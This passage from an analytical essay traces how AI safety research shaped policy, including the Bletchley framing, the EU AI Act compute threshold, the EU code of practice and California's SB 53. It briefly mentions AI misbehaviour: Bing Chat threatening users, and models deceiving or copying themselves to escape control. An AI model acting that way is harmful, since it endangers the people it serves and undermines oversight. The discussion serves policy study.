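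In July the term referred to models that might be dangerous, but under the October definition a model qualifies if it is as capable as the best. The new definition is much easier to apply, since an official needs only a list of the leading models. It also leaves out some systems that could matter for safety. For example, the discussion paper excluded AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it does only one kind of task.

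The eight outside experts who commented on the discussion paper ranged from Paul Christiano, who works on keeping advanced AI under human control, to Arvind Narayanan, a well-known sceptic about AI catastrophe. The paper grouped risks under societal harms, misuse and loss of control, with sections on bias, jobs and the quality of public information. It also acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated. Researchers, some of whom were working for the companies involved, therefore supplied the term and the reasons for concern, and the government decided what the term would cover.

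Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They acknowledged fairness, bias and privacy in a paragraph about AI in general, then described risks from frontier AI, including deliberate misuse and models that do not do what people intend. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also widened the British definition of frontier AI slightly to include specialised systems that could cause harm. Their agreed agenda was almost entirely about frontier risk, and it included building shared evidence, evaluation metrics, testing tools and expertise in government.

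Later decisions followed this framing closely. According to the UK government (2023), on the second day ten countries and the EU, this time without China, agreed with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on testing the next generation of models. The summit also led to the international review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes as covering the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. So a framing that came partly from research determined what kind of research governments then paid for, which is close to what the conceptual view predicts.

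Research was not the only influence on the framing, however. The Washington think tank CSIS noted in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that the discussion of cyber misuse seemed to cover only attackers who do not work for a state. Many people who worked on AI and cybersecurity in Washington were worried mainly about China. Nothing in the research suggested that states were less dangerous than criminals, but Britain had invited China to the summit, and an argument about Chinese hacking would have spoiled it.

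### What the critics said was missing

Many civil rights and labour groups thought the summit had chosen the wrong risks and worried that attention to frontier models would distract officials from harms that were already happening, such as discrimination by automated systems and job losses. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, made a milder version of this point at the American embassy on the first day, asking whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. Some critics went further and argued that powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety. CSIS reports that most of the civil society groups that came to London for the summit were not on the guest list and met at the British Library instead.

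The UK government's summary of the preparations describes events attended by hundreds of people, businesses and organisations, so the government could answer that it had listened to them. But a group that is consulted beforehand has much less influence than one that attends the meeting where governments agree on an agenda.

The critics have a stronger case against the agenda than against the documents. The discussion paper covered bias and employment at some length, and the declaration mentioned bias, so readers could see that the government had not forgotten these harms. But these harms did not get a testing programme or a promise of joint action on the same scale as frontier risks did. An official who joined the new institute the following year would have had a job focused on frontier models, even if she had read about discrimination.

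### How to measure a change of framing

Researchers can count how often framings appear in official documents, which gives better evidence than anecdotes. They would collect comparable documents, such as annual strategy papers, from before and after a finding. Two coders, working separately and with the date hidden, would record the danger, cause, victims and responsible agency in each document, then compare their answers. A list of keywords isn't enough, because a ministry can start writing "frontier AI" without changing how it understands the problem.

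The before-and-after comparison also needs a control group. Suppose a testing body briefs five ministries on a hacking result and does not brief five others. Researchers collect 20 papers from each group before the briefing and 20 after it. Among the briefed ministries, the number of papers that treat AI hacking as a matter of national security rises from 4 to 11, or from 20% to 55%. Among the others it rises from 3 to 7, or from 15% to 35%. The briefing can then explain at most the difference between the two increases:

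(55% − 20%) − (35% − 15%) = 15 percentage points

That is only three papers out of 20, which could easily be chance. A researcher who looked only at the briefed ministries would have reported a 35-point increase and credited all of it to the briefing. The studies in Haas's journal issue used a looser version of the same design, comparing officials' beliefs over time within a country and between countries with and without an active expert community.

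### What US state committees wrote about

The best example of this type of coding is a study of American state governments by Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*. By the time of the study, 31 states had set up committees to examine AI, and 18 of these had published reports, from 5 to 100 pages long. The team coded every explicit mention of a risk, so "There is a risk that individual data is leaked" counted but "data privacy is important" did not. They then matched the risks to the categories of the AI Risk Repository, a database drawn from 65 research documents, and compared how often each risk came up.

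| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

(The article's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but 3 reports out of 18 would be just under 17%, so the figure in the table is probably the right one.)

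The overall difference between the two sets of documents was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the test for individual risks was lenient, and with 18 reports, a single committee can change a figure by more than five percentage points. The repository's documents were written to classify AI risks, so they mention more of them than a five-page report can. That could explain why the states' figures are often lower, but not why they are much higher for transparency and unequal performance.

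This evidence is mixed for the conceptual view. At least 12 of the 18 reports came out in 2024 or 2025, after Bletchley, yet none of the 18 mentions the risk that AI might pursue its own goals. If frontier research had changed how officials in general define the problem, at least some of the reports should have reflected that. But the committees had clearly absorbed the research on biased algorithms, which is older and had more time to spread. They also had a different job from the delegates at Bletchley. State governments run schools, courts and benefit offices, where a biased system is a more likely problem than one that pursues its own goals.

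The committees' choice of outside participants may be part of the explanation. A committee that hears mostly from companies that sell AI will probably hear more about using it than about losing control of it. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups. The study found that industry had a central role in most committees, and that the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks. In health, for example, benefits scored 23 out of 36 for depth of discussion, and risks scored 17.

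Migineishvili and colleagues compared the two sets of documents only once, so their study cannot show whether any finding changed a committee's mind. But their categories are public and many of the committees publish every year, so someone could apply the same coding to reports written after the response to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and see whether the figure for cyberattacks has changed from 16%.

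### How officials revise their estimates

Coded documents show what a committee agreed to publish. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) instead reports experiments on how individuals' beliefs change. The experiments involved 400 people at the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, most of them at workshops or headquarters. About 21% were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff. The experiments were about aid programmes, such as cash payments to families whose children attend school.

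The experimenters asked each participant how much a programme would raise school enrolment, and had them assign probabilities to a range of possible effects. Then they showed the participant two hypothetical studies and asked again. They randomly varied whether the studies' results were better or worse than the participant had expected, and whether the results came with narrow error ranges, wide ones or none.

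The right amount to change one's mind follows from a simple rule:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the weight the study deserves. It equals the variance (a measure of uncertainty) of the old belief divided by the sum of that variance and the study's variance. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 3 points and a study finds a rise of 5. If her belief and the study are equally uncertain, *k* is one half and she should move to 4. If the study's variance is three times that of her belief, *k* is one quarter and she should move only to 3.5.

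The participants did change their estimates, which is some support for the idea that research can change officials' beliefs. But they departed from the rule by responding more to good news than to bad news and by paying too little attention to how precise the studies were. Together these errors could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone with the same starting beliefs who followed the rule. They were also too confident. The range they were 95% sure contained the true effect was 31% narrower than it should have been.

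Researchers made these mistakes about as much as policymakers did. The groups differed more in their initial expectations. Policymakers expected larger effects and were surer of them, even though they knew less about the programmes. Participants took better account of the precision of results when they saw the number of people in a study than when they saw the equivalent error range.

That last finding could be useful to AI testers. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the newer OpenAI model succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs. A model with a true success rate of 80% would still do that about 7% of the time, so 12 runs leave some doubt. An official may grasp this uncertainty more easily from "12 runs" than from an error range.

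It is less clear whether the preference for good news carries over to AI. A test that reveals a dangerous capability is bad news for most people, so officials might respond to it too weakly, but an official who has been asking for a bigger safety budget may welcome it. The participants were also judging made-up studies, at events for people who already had some interest in evidence, and nothing depended on their answers. More importantly, Vivalt and Coville measured how far people moved an estimate on a question somebody else had defined. An official could get much better at revising such estimates and still never ask whether enrolment was the right thing to measure.

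### Whether testing narrows the problem

Critics of evaluation worry that officials may mistake better-documented risks for larger ones. Suppose that a testing institute hires security specialists because it knows how to test hacking. Security agencies find the results useful and ask for more, so the next budget pays for a harder hacking test. After a few years, officials have a great deal of evidence about cyber and biological misuse and very little about discrimination, employment or the slow weakening of institutions.

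Some work supports part of this view. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski, whose work Migineishvili and colleagues discuss, argues that regulating AI through risk assessment can hide the harms that are hardest to quantify. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025), in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, make a related point about AI systems that remember their users and talk to them for months. Harms such as emotional dependence and the loss of independent judgement build up gradually, while most assessments take place before release or at fixed intervals. Their conclusions rest on a workshop with 13 specialists, four of them from regulatory bodies, so they are informed opinion more than measurement, but a test that lasts an afternoon will not detect a harm that takes a year to develop.

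The objection doesn't explain Bletchley, though, because officials chose to concentrate on the frontier before there were good tests for it, and funded the tests afterwards. In October 2023 the UK government described safety testing as ad hoc and without established standards. Discrimination is also one of the easier harms to measure. A tester can give a hiring system the same application under different names and compare the results, which takes less time and money than building a simulated company network. If officials had chosen risks just because they were measurable, bias would have been near the top of the agenda. It seems more likely that they chose the risks for their severity and their interest to security agencies, and that testing has since made the choice harder to reverse.

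The usual reply to the objection is that measurable risks are the ones that can be checked independently. If a company reports that its model can't help with an attack, AISI can test that claim, and another country's institute can repeat the test. Officials have no comparable way to check a claim that AI is weakening public institutions, and may end up believing whoever is most persuasive. Independent checking matters a lot when the companies that sell frontier models hold most of the knowledge about them. Resources are also limited, so it makes sense to spend them on questions that can be settled.

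This is a good reason to run the feasible tests, but it does not justify treating untested risks as small. Some of the neglected harms can be measured in other ways. Statistical agencies can track employment in exposed occupations, and researchers can survey users of AI companions every few months, though neither would produce an answer in the week of a model's release. A regulator could also publish a list of risks for which it has no good evidence alongside the test results, so that ministers could at least see where evidence is missing.

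### What would refute this view

If this view is right, officials will define the problem differently after research reaches them, and their definitions will change more than those of officials it doesn't reach. Research would not explain the shift if coders found the same shift in ministries that never received a finding, or found that it began before the finding existed. The UK financial authorities' 2026 statement on frontier AI would be a good document to examine, because coders could compare it with the same authorities' earlier publications.

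Briefing a random selection of officials on the research would test the view more directly. If the briefing raised their estimates of the danger but didn't change how they define the problem, that would count against the view. It would also count against the view if officials had written details from particular studies into most AI rules without changing their general understanding.

A concept that shapes officials' decisions should also outlast a change of leadership. If officials dropped the Bletchley agenda as soon as several governments turned away from safety in 2025, it had probably changed little more than the words they used. Where the staff, tests and reports continued under new names, the concept had more influence on decisions.

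Defenders of the view can always answer a negative result by saying that ideas need more time, so they should name a deadline in advance. Weiss's five or ten years would put the deadline for the Bletchley framing between 2028 and 2033. If reports from American state committees still do not mention loss of control by then, it will be hard to argue that the idea only needs more time.

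## The view that research supplies the content of rules

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, places extra duties on developers who used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. A change in how officials define a problem can't explain why a law contains one number and not another. If researchers suggested counting calculations and also chose the figure, they supplied part of the law directly, which is instrumental use.

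This view is best supported where a rule contains a detail that researchers had already published and officials would probably not have thought of themselves. The AI Act's threshold, the list of risks in the EU's code of practice and California's law SB 53 all contain such details. But officials also changed or left out much of what the researchers had proposed.

### The compute threshold in the EU AI Act

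Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation. A common estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3 70B, which has about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of words in its training text). The training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under two-thirds of the EU threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) gives an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, which is above the threshold.

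The July 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation* has an appendix on how a law could identify models that might be dangerous. The definition was meant to be one a regulator could apply before training began, when there is no model to test. One option was to cover every general-purpose model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10²⁶ FLOP". This would be simple and objective, and a company that can pay for that much compute can probably also pay to comply. But training methods improve, so developers can build more capable models with the same compute each year, and models below a fixed threshold become more likely to be dangerous. The appendix suggested lowering the threshold over time, based on new models' scores on standard tests. It made no definite recommendation.

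President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the same figure, 10²⁶. This threshold was the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. President Trump later revoked the order. In Brussels, the idea came up late in negotiations over the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the political deal of 8 December 2023, reports that negotiators debated figures from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ and chose 10²⁵. It links the negotiators' "simple" approach to the July paper.

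Researchers very likely supplied the method, though EU negotiators may have taken it from the American order issued five weeks earlier rather than from the paper. Researchers probably did not supply the number. The highest number that negotiators debated was 100,000 times the lowest, which suggests that no study had settled what it should be.

Negotiators left out the automatic lowering of the threshold, although the Commission can change the figure. They also cut the direct link to danger. A model above the threshold counts as having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The British definition of frontier AI from October 2023 is similar. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that, read literally, any leading model would qualify, even one with nearly perfect safeguards, and argues that the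 Act must also require an actual systemic risk. Developers can contest the label by arguing that their model poses no such risk.

A week before the deal, Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies general-purpose models, proposed a different test, with stricter duties for models that had a large demonstrated effect on society. It suggested measures such as the number of users or of applications built on a model, and wanted the AI Office to set the threshold. The Act lets the Commission consider a model's reach, and presumes a large reach at 10,000 registered business users. But the Digital Markets Act, an earlier EU law on large platforms, also uses 10,000 business users, so negotiators probably took the number from that law.

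Most of the detailed research on the threshold came after the deal. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, had advised on the Act since 2020, but it began its technical study of compute and systemic risk only after negotiators had agreed. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, which argues in detail for using compute as a first filter, appeared in May 2024.

The later work mostly suggests that the 10²⁵ threshold is too low. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark predicted that it would catch more companies than regulators expected, since many had spent over $10 million on a training run but very few had spent $100 million. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he had a stake in the question. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10²⁵ and only two above 10²⁶ by April 2025, and forecast between 103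 and 306 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it twice a year. They wanted it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because the regulator can properly examine only a limited number. They also warned that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, since newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation while answering or from training data that other models generate.

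This decision met several of Weiss's conditions for direct use. It was well defined, the Commission had the authority to make it, and the advice was clear. Revising the threshold also had political support from France and Germany, which wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio favoured a revision too, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yet the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The amendments to the Act that took effect that July left the duties on general-purpose models in place, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (Mondaq).

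The threshold therefore remains at 10²⁵ in December 2026. It now has real consequences because, since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies instead on a classified test of cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

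### The four risks in the EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting companies, academics and civil society, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their legal duties. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral (Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026)).

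The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory to it must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful, large-scale manipulation of people. All four have clear forerunners in research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues in May 2023, listed nine dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. They included cyber-offence, acquiring weapons, persuasion and manipulation, and several abilities that would help a model escape control, such as deception and copying itself to other computers.

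The path from there to the code is unusually easy to follow. In November 2023 the Bletchley Declaration warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the AI Act's preamble, which credits "international approaches" and also mentions weapons, cyberattacks and self-copying models. The shared wording is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The code then reduced the preamble's long list to a short one with definitions and required steps.

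Some of the code's drafters had also written the research. Bengio chaired one of the code's working groups, and Markus Anderljung, lead author on *Frontier AI Regulation*, was vice-chair of another. Both had also co-written the May 2023 paper. The Commission had appointed these researchers to help draft the code, so they didn't have to persuade a regulator to adopt their list.

The list also got shorter. The first draft, from November 2024, had six risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, the list no longer required every signatory to assess the automation of AI research or large-scale discrimination. Signatories must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have much more freedom to decide whether discrimination counts as one.

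The Act's definition of systemic risk explains this choice better than the amount of research on each risk does. In the comparison by Migineishvili and colleagues, more research documents mentioned unfair discrimination than AI pursuing its own goals. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small, old model can discriminate too. Critics could fairly reply that a widely used model spreads its bias much further. Whether or not they are right, the legal definition determined which research findings the drafters could use.

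The Commission began checking compliance soon after its enforcement powers took effect. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, some of which concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

Research is also helping to interpret the code. One of the code's commitments requires a company to decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who independently checks it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses what this means in law, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and gives companies a checklist. Its effect will probably be less visible than the compute threshold's, but a compliance officer who follows the checklist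 would be applying research directly.

### California's report and SB 53

California comes closest to the usual model, in which a government asks experts for advice and then legislates. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut their models down. He asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for advice on what to do instead. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

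The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, security and testing, and about how they acquire data and what effects their models have after release. It also called for whistleblower protections, a system for reporting harmful incidents, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. It advised against basing thresholds on compute alone, and it did not endorse a particular bill.

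The month after the report came out, Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, added most of the transparency rules to a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. All covered developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

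| The report's recommendation | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Disclose safety practices and testing | Adopted |
| Report harmful incidents | Adopted, for a narrow class of critical incidents |
| Protect whistleblowers | Adopted, mainly for staff who work on risk |
| Do not rely on compute alone | Adopted in part, by adding a revenue test |
| Protect outside researchers who test models | Left out |
| Disclose data sources and effects after release | Left out |

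The report seems less influential than the table suggests, because Wiener already had the same ideas before it appeared. A year before the experts finished, SB 1047 included published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Wiener had also put whistleblower protection into SB 53 before the report came out.

The legislator needed a version that the governor would sign. The report seems to have helped by showing which parts of the vetoed bill had expert support, and the new bill kept those parts and dropped the shutdown requirement. This use of the report was partly symbolic, since it helped justify what he already roughly wanted to do, but the report probably affected the text too. The report had also favoured outside checking. A July 2025 version of the bill required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement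 before the final vote.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and each year after that.

### Rules that produce evidence

A legislator who waits for good evidence about frontier models may wait a long time, because companies hold much of it and have little reason to release it. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, and 19 other scholars, including Li, Chayes and Cuéllar, argued in the journal *Science* in July 2025 that governments should write rules that generate evidence, and then use that evidence in later rules.

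In an interview in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani said companies could disclose how they reduce risks. Governments could encourage outside testing before release, with published results and a clear account of how much time and access the testers had. Legal protection would let independent researchers look for flaws without fear of being sued or banned. The scholars also wanted governments to monitor harms after release and to agree in advance on "if-then" plans, so that people who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

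Suppose a state requires companies to report AI incidents and receives 40 reports in the first year. Thirty involve AI agents deleting or leaking company data, and none involve weapons. The next legislature would have a reason to look at agents first, which no expert panel could have given it beforehand. It would also have to ask whether companies recognise and report all types of incident equally well.

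Stephen Casper and colleagues have complained that demands for evidence can become an excuse for delay, and the proposal answers part of that complaint. The proposal works less well for rare disasters, because a country could collect incident reports for a decade without learning much about a danger that has not yet occurred. It also depends on disclosure rules that are hard to pass. SB 53 adopted some of the evidence-producing measures but not the protection for outside researchers, so California will learn mostly from what companies choose to write down.

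When rules require evidence, regulators have to decide how much testing they can fairly demand. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) worked out what this could mean for tests of AI models. Nine of them work at the AI Office, which had organised a workshop on the subject in April 2025, according to the European Commission (2026). They wrote in a personal capacity.

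A test is suitable if the regulator can learn enough from it about a particular risk. It should be realistic, rigorous, tied to that risk and sensitive enough to distinguish between models, so a hacking quiz that every model passes is no longer suitable. A test is necessary if no less burdensome test is at least as informative. It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh what the regulator learns.

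An invented example shows how the last two conditions differ. Test A costs €5,000 and identifies 70 out of 100 dangerous models. Test B costs €40,000 and identifies 90, and test C costs €60,000 and identifies 85. The regulator can't justify C, because B is cheaper and better. A and B are each the cheapest way to reach their level of accuracy, so both are necessary in the legal sense. The regulator then has to balance accuracy against cost, and might ask for A from a small company with a weak model and B from the developer of a leading one.

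Real tests are harder to rank. The paper compares three that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap but points the model to the relevant code, so a failure is informative but a success is only weak evidence of ability. BountyBench more closely resembles the work of security professionals and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and appears to cost the most. A regulator could start with the cheap test and move to the others only if the model passes. The leading models of late 2026 would very probably pass the first test at once, so this approach would mainly save money for developers of weaker models.

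The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for measuring how informative a test is or weighing that against its cost, so officials will still have to use judgement. The code of practice already called for more thorough evaluations where lighter ones raised concerns. The paper therefore explains and refines an existing rule at least as much as it proposes a new one.

### Experiments with city governments

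None of these histories has a control group. Outside AI, *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, officials were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they heard the findings.

In the other experiment, the team invited a random selection of mayors to a short session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, the team checked which municipalities sent such letters. Attending the session had raised the chance that a mayor's municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, or roughly a third.

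Mayors who turn up to a session on research may be keener on new ideas than those who stay away, so the team could not simply compare the two. It compared everyone it had invited with everyone it had not, and then adjusted for attendance:

effect of attending = difference between invited and uninvited groups ÷ share of invited mayors who attended

If, for example, 40% of the invited mayors attended and the invited group was 4 percentage points more likely to send letters, the effect of attending would be 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 percentage points. This assumes the invitation alone changed nothing.

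DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their own letters and messages, with help from a team of behavioural scientists. The cities later adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases. The strength of the result made little difference. Whether the city was already sending the letter mattered most. Cities kept the change 67% of the time when the trial had altered an existing letter, and 12% of the time when it had needed a new one. The cities did not choose at random which trials used existing letters, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the Brazilian experiment, but the gap is very large.

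Together, the two studies suggest that officials can act directly on research but often don't, even when the research is their own. There are good reasons to doubt that the numbers apply to AI. A reminder letter is cheap and has few opponents, and a mayor's office can decide to send one on its own. An AI law imposes costs on some of the richest companies in the world and has to get through a legislature.

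More importantly, the mayors learned that a remedy works, whereas most AI safety research shows that a danger exists, or may exist, but not which rule would reduce it. Nobody has compared countries with and without a compute threshold, and a trial would be nearly impossible because so few governments make such rules.

The finding about existing letters may transfer better, because it concerns how organisations work more than what they decide. The AI Act's two levels of duty follow the structure of the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts basic duties on all platforms and heavier duties on very large ones. A compute figure fitted easily into that structure, while Stanford CRFM's impact test would have required the AI Office to collect data that did not yet exist.

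### Whether the rules only write down existing practice

A sceptic can accept that these rules resemble published research and still deny that research produced them. On this account, legislators copied the industry's existing practices and chose the ones developers minded least. By the time governments legislated, leading developers were already testing for weapons and hacking risks, publishing safety frameworks and releasing reports on their models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish such frameworks. Even SB 53's introduction acknowledges that developers had adopted them voluntarily. Stanford CRFM similarly argued that its disclosure proposals would cost little because most developers already did the basic work.

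The objection is partly right about where the content came from, but research and practice are less separate than it implies. Researchers inside and outside the companies designed many of these tests and frameworks, so a law that copies company practice may still contain their work.

The view is less convincing if it means that the rules change nothing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety report about three weeks later. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its report by the time it releases a new frontier model. A company that breaks its own published framework can now face a penalty, and one that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The law also applies to companies that made no commitments in Seoul.

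But large developers still write their own frameworks under SB 53. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less now that breaking a promise is expensive, and the law would then have weakened a voluntary practice. Comparing each company's frameworks from before and after January 2026 would show whether this has happened.

### What would refute this view

The view would be hard to defend if the provisions that seem to come from research predated it. SB 53 already presents this problem to some extent, because much of it was in SB 1047. Someone could test the AI Act the same way by finding the negotiators' working papers from all of 2023. If a compute threshold appears in any written before July, *Frontier AI Regulation* was not its source. A calculation beside the figure 10²⁵ would show that research had more to do with the number than the public record suggests.

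On this view, rules should also change when the research behind them changes. The Commission's decision on the compute threshold is a useful test, because its own science service published a study recommending a specific new figure. If the Commission raises the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ and gives the study's reasons, that would be fairly clear instrumental use. If it keeps 10²⁵ for years while the number of covered models passes 100, research will have supplied a starting point that officials did not revise. A change that came only after a trade dispute or a complaint from a large European developer would suggest the study mattered less than the pressure.

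The strongest evidence against the view would be similar rules written by governments that received no research. A researcher could take the provisions in AI laws around the world, remove those copied from another government, and count how many of the rest contain a detail that first appeared in a study. If hardly any did, the EU threshold would look like an exception.

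## The view that politics and incidents decide and research follows

In 2022 France proposed that the EU AI Act should cover general-purpose models. About 18 months later it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them and argued that companies should regulate themselves. No study from those months is an obvious cause of the change, but a French company, Mistral, had started building such models. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, cites this reversal as evidence that governments had begun to turn away from AI safety before President Trump's second term.

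The story also fits the broader view that interests, elections and visible failures move officials, who then cite whatever research suits them. The best argument for this view is that policies differ between countries and sometimes reverse within months, while findings about AI risk build up gradually and nearly every government can read the same ones. Evidence available to everyone can't by itself explain why one government regulates and another does not, or why a government changes its mind in the week after an election.

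The research literature is also so large and divided that an official can find a respectable study for almost any position. A minister whose country has one promising AI company may sincerely find studies of compliance costs more convincing than studies of catastrophe. Someone who holds this view can accept that researchers supplied the idea of a compute threshold and still argue that politicians decided whether to have one.

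### Policy-based evidence making

Policy-based evidence making means commissioning or selecting research to support a policy that officials have already chosen. The phrase reverses "evidence-based policy making", and people use it as an insult. Anne Glover, when she was chief scientific adviser to the European Commission, gave the example of a commissioner who decides over a weekend that the EU should ban credit cards because they lead people into debt, and on Monday tells the head of the department to find the evidence.

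In 2006 a House of Commons committee accepted that a government may have good reasons to act without evidence, or even against it, but said that ministers should admit when they are doing so.

Research commissioned to support a decision can be biased even if it contains no errors. A minister who wants to exempt domestic AI developers from a rule could ask economists what the rule would cost those developers. The economists might get the figure right, but if nobody asks them what harm the rule would prevent, the minister can quote a large cost with no benefit to compare it with. Checking the economists' calculations would not reveal this bias. A reader would learn more by finding out whether the minister had announced the exemption before commissioning the study, and whether the ministry has other studies that it never published.

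Some research that comes after a decision is honest, because governments often decide what to do and then ask how to do it. For example, the European Commission's study of the compute threshold came after the political deal but recommended a different number, which suggests that it wasn't commissioned to justify the existing policy.

### Demands for more evidence

An official who opposes a rule does not need a study that supports her position, because she can say that the evidence is not good enough yet. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such demands for better evidence can keep governments from ever getting it.

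Part of their argument is that the existing evidence is lopsided. Companies choose what to disclose. In early 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft patched the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to study. Testers can easily see whether a model insults a group of people, but finding subtle bias in the ideas it associates with them takes more work. And there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and those successes made engineers less inclined to listen to warnings. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect some risks, even if everyone involved is honest.

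Casper and colleagues describe how industries fought regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone-destroying chemicals and fossil fuels by promoting biased studies and telling the public that there was too little evidence to act. They print three quotations without names and ask the reader to guess the subject of each. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965: "We should take no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence." Another is from Fred Singer, who argued in 1990 that climate science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". The third is from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, arguing that current evidence did not justify the precaution.

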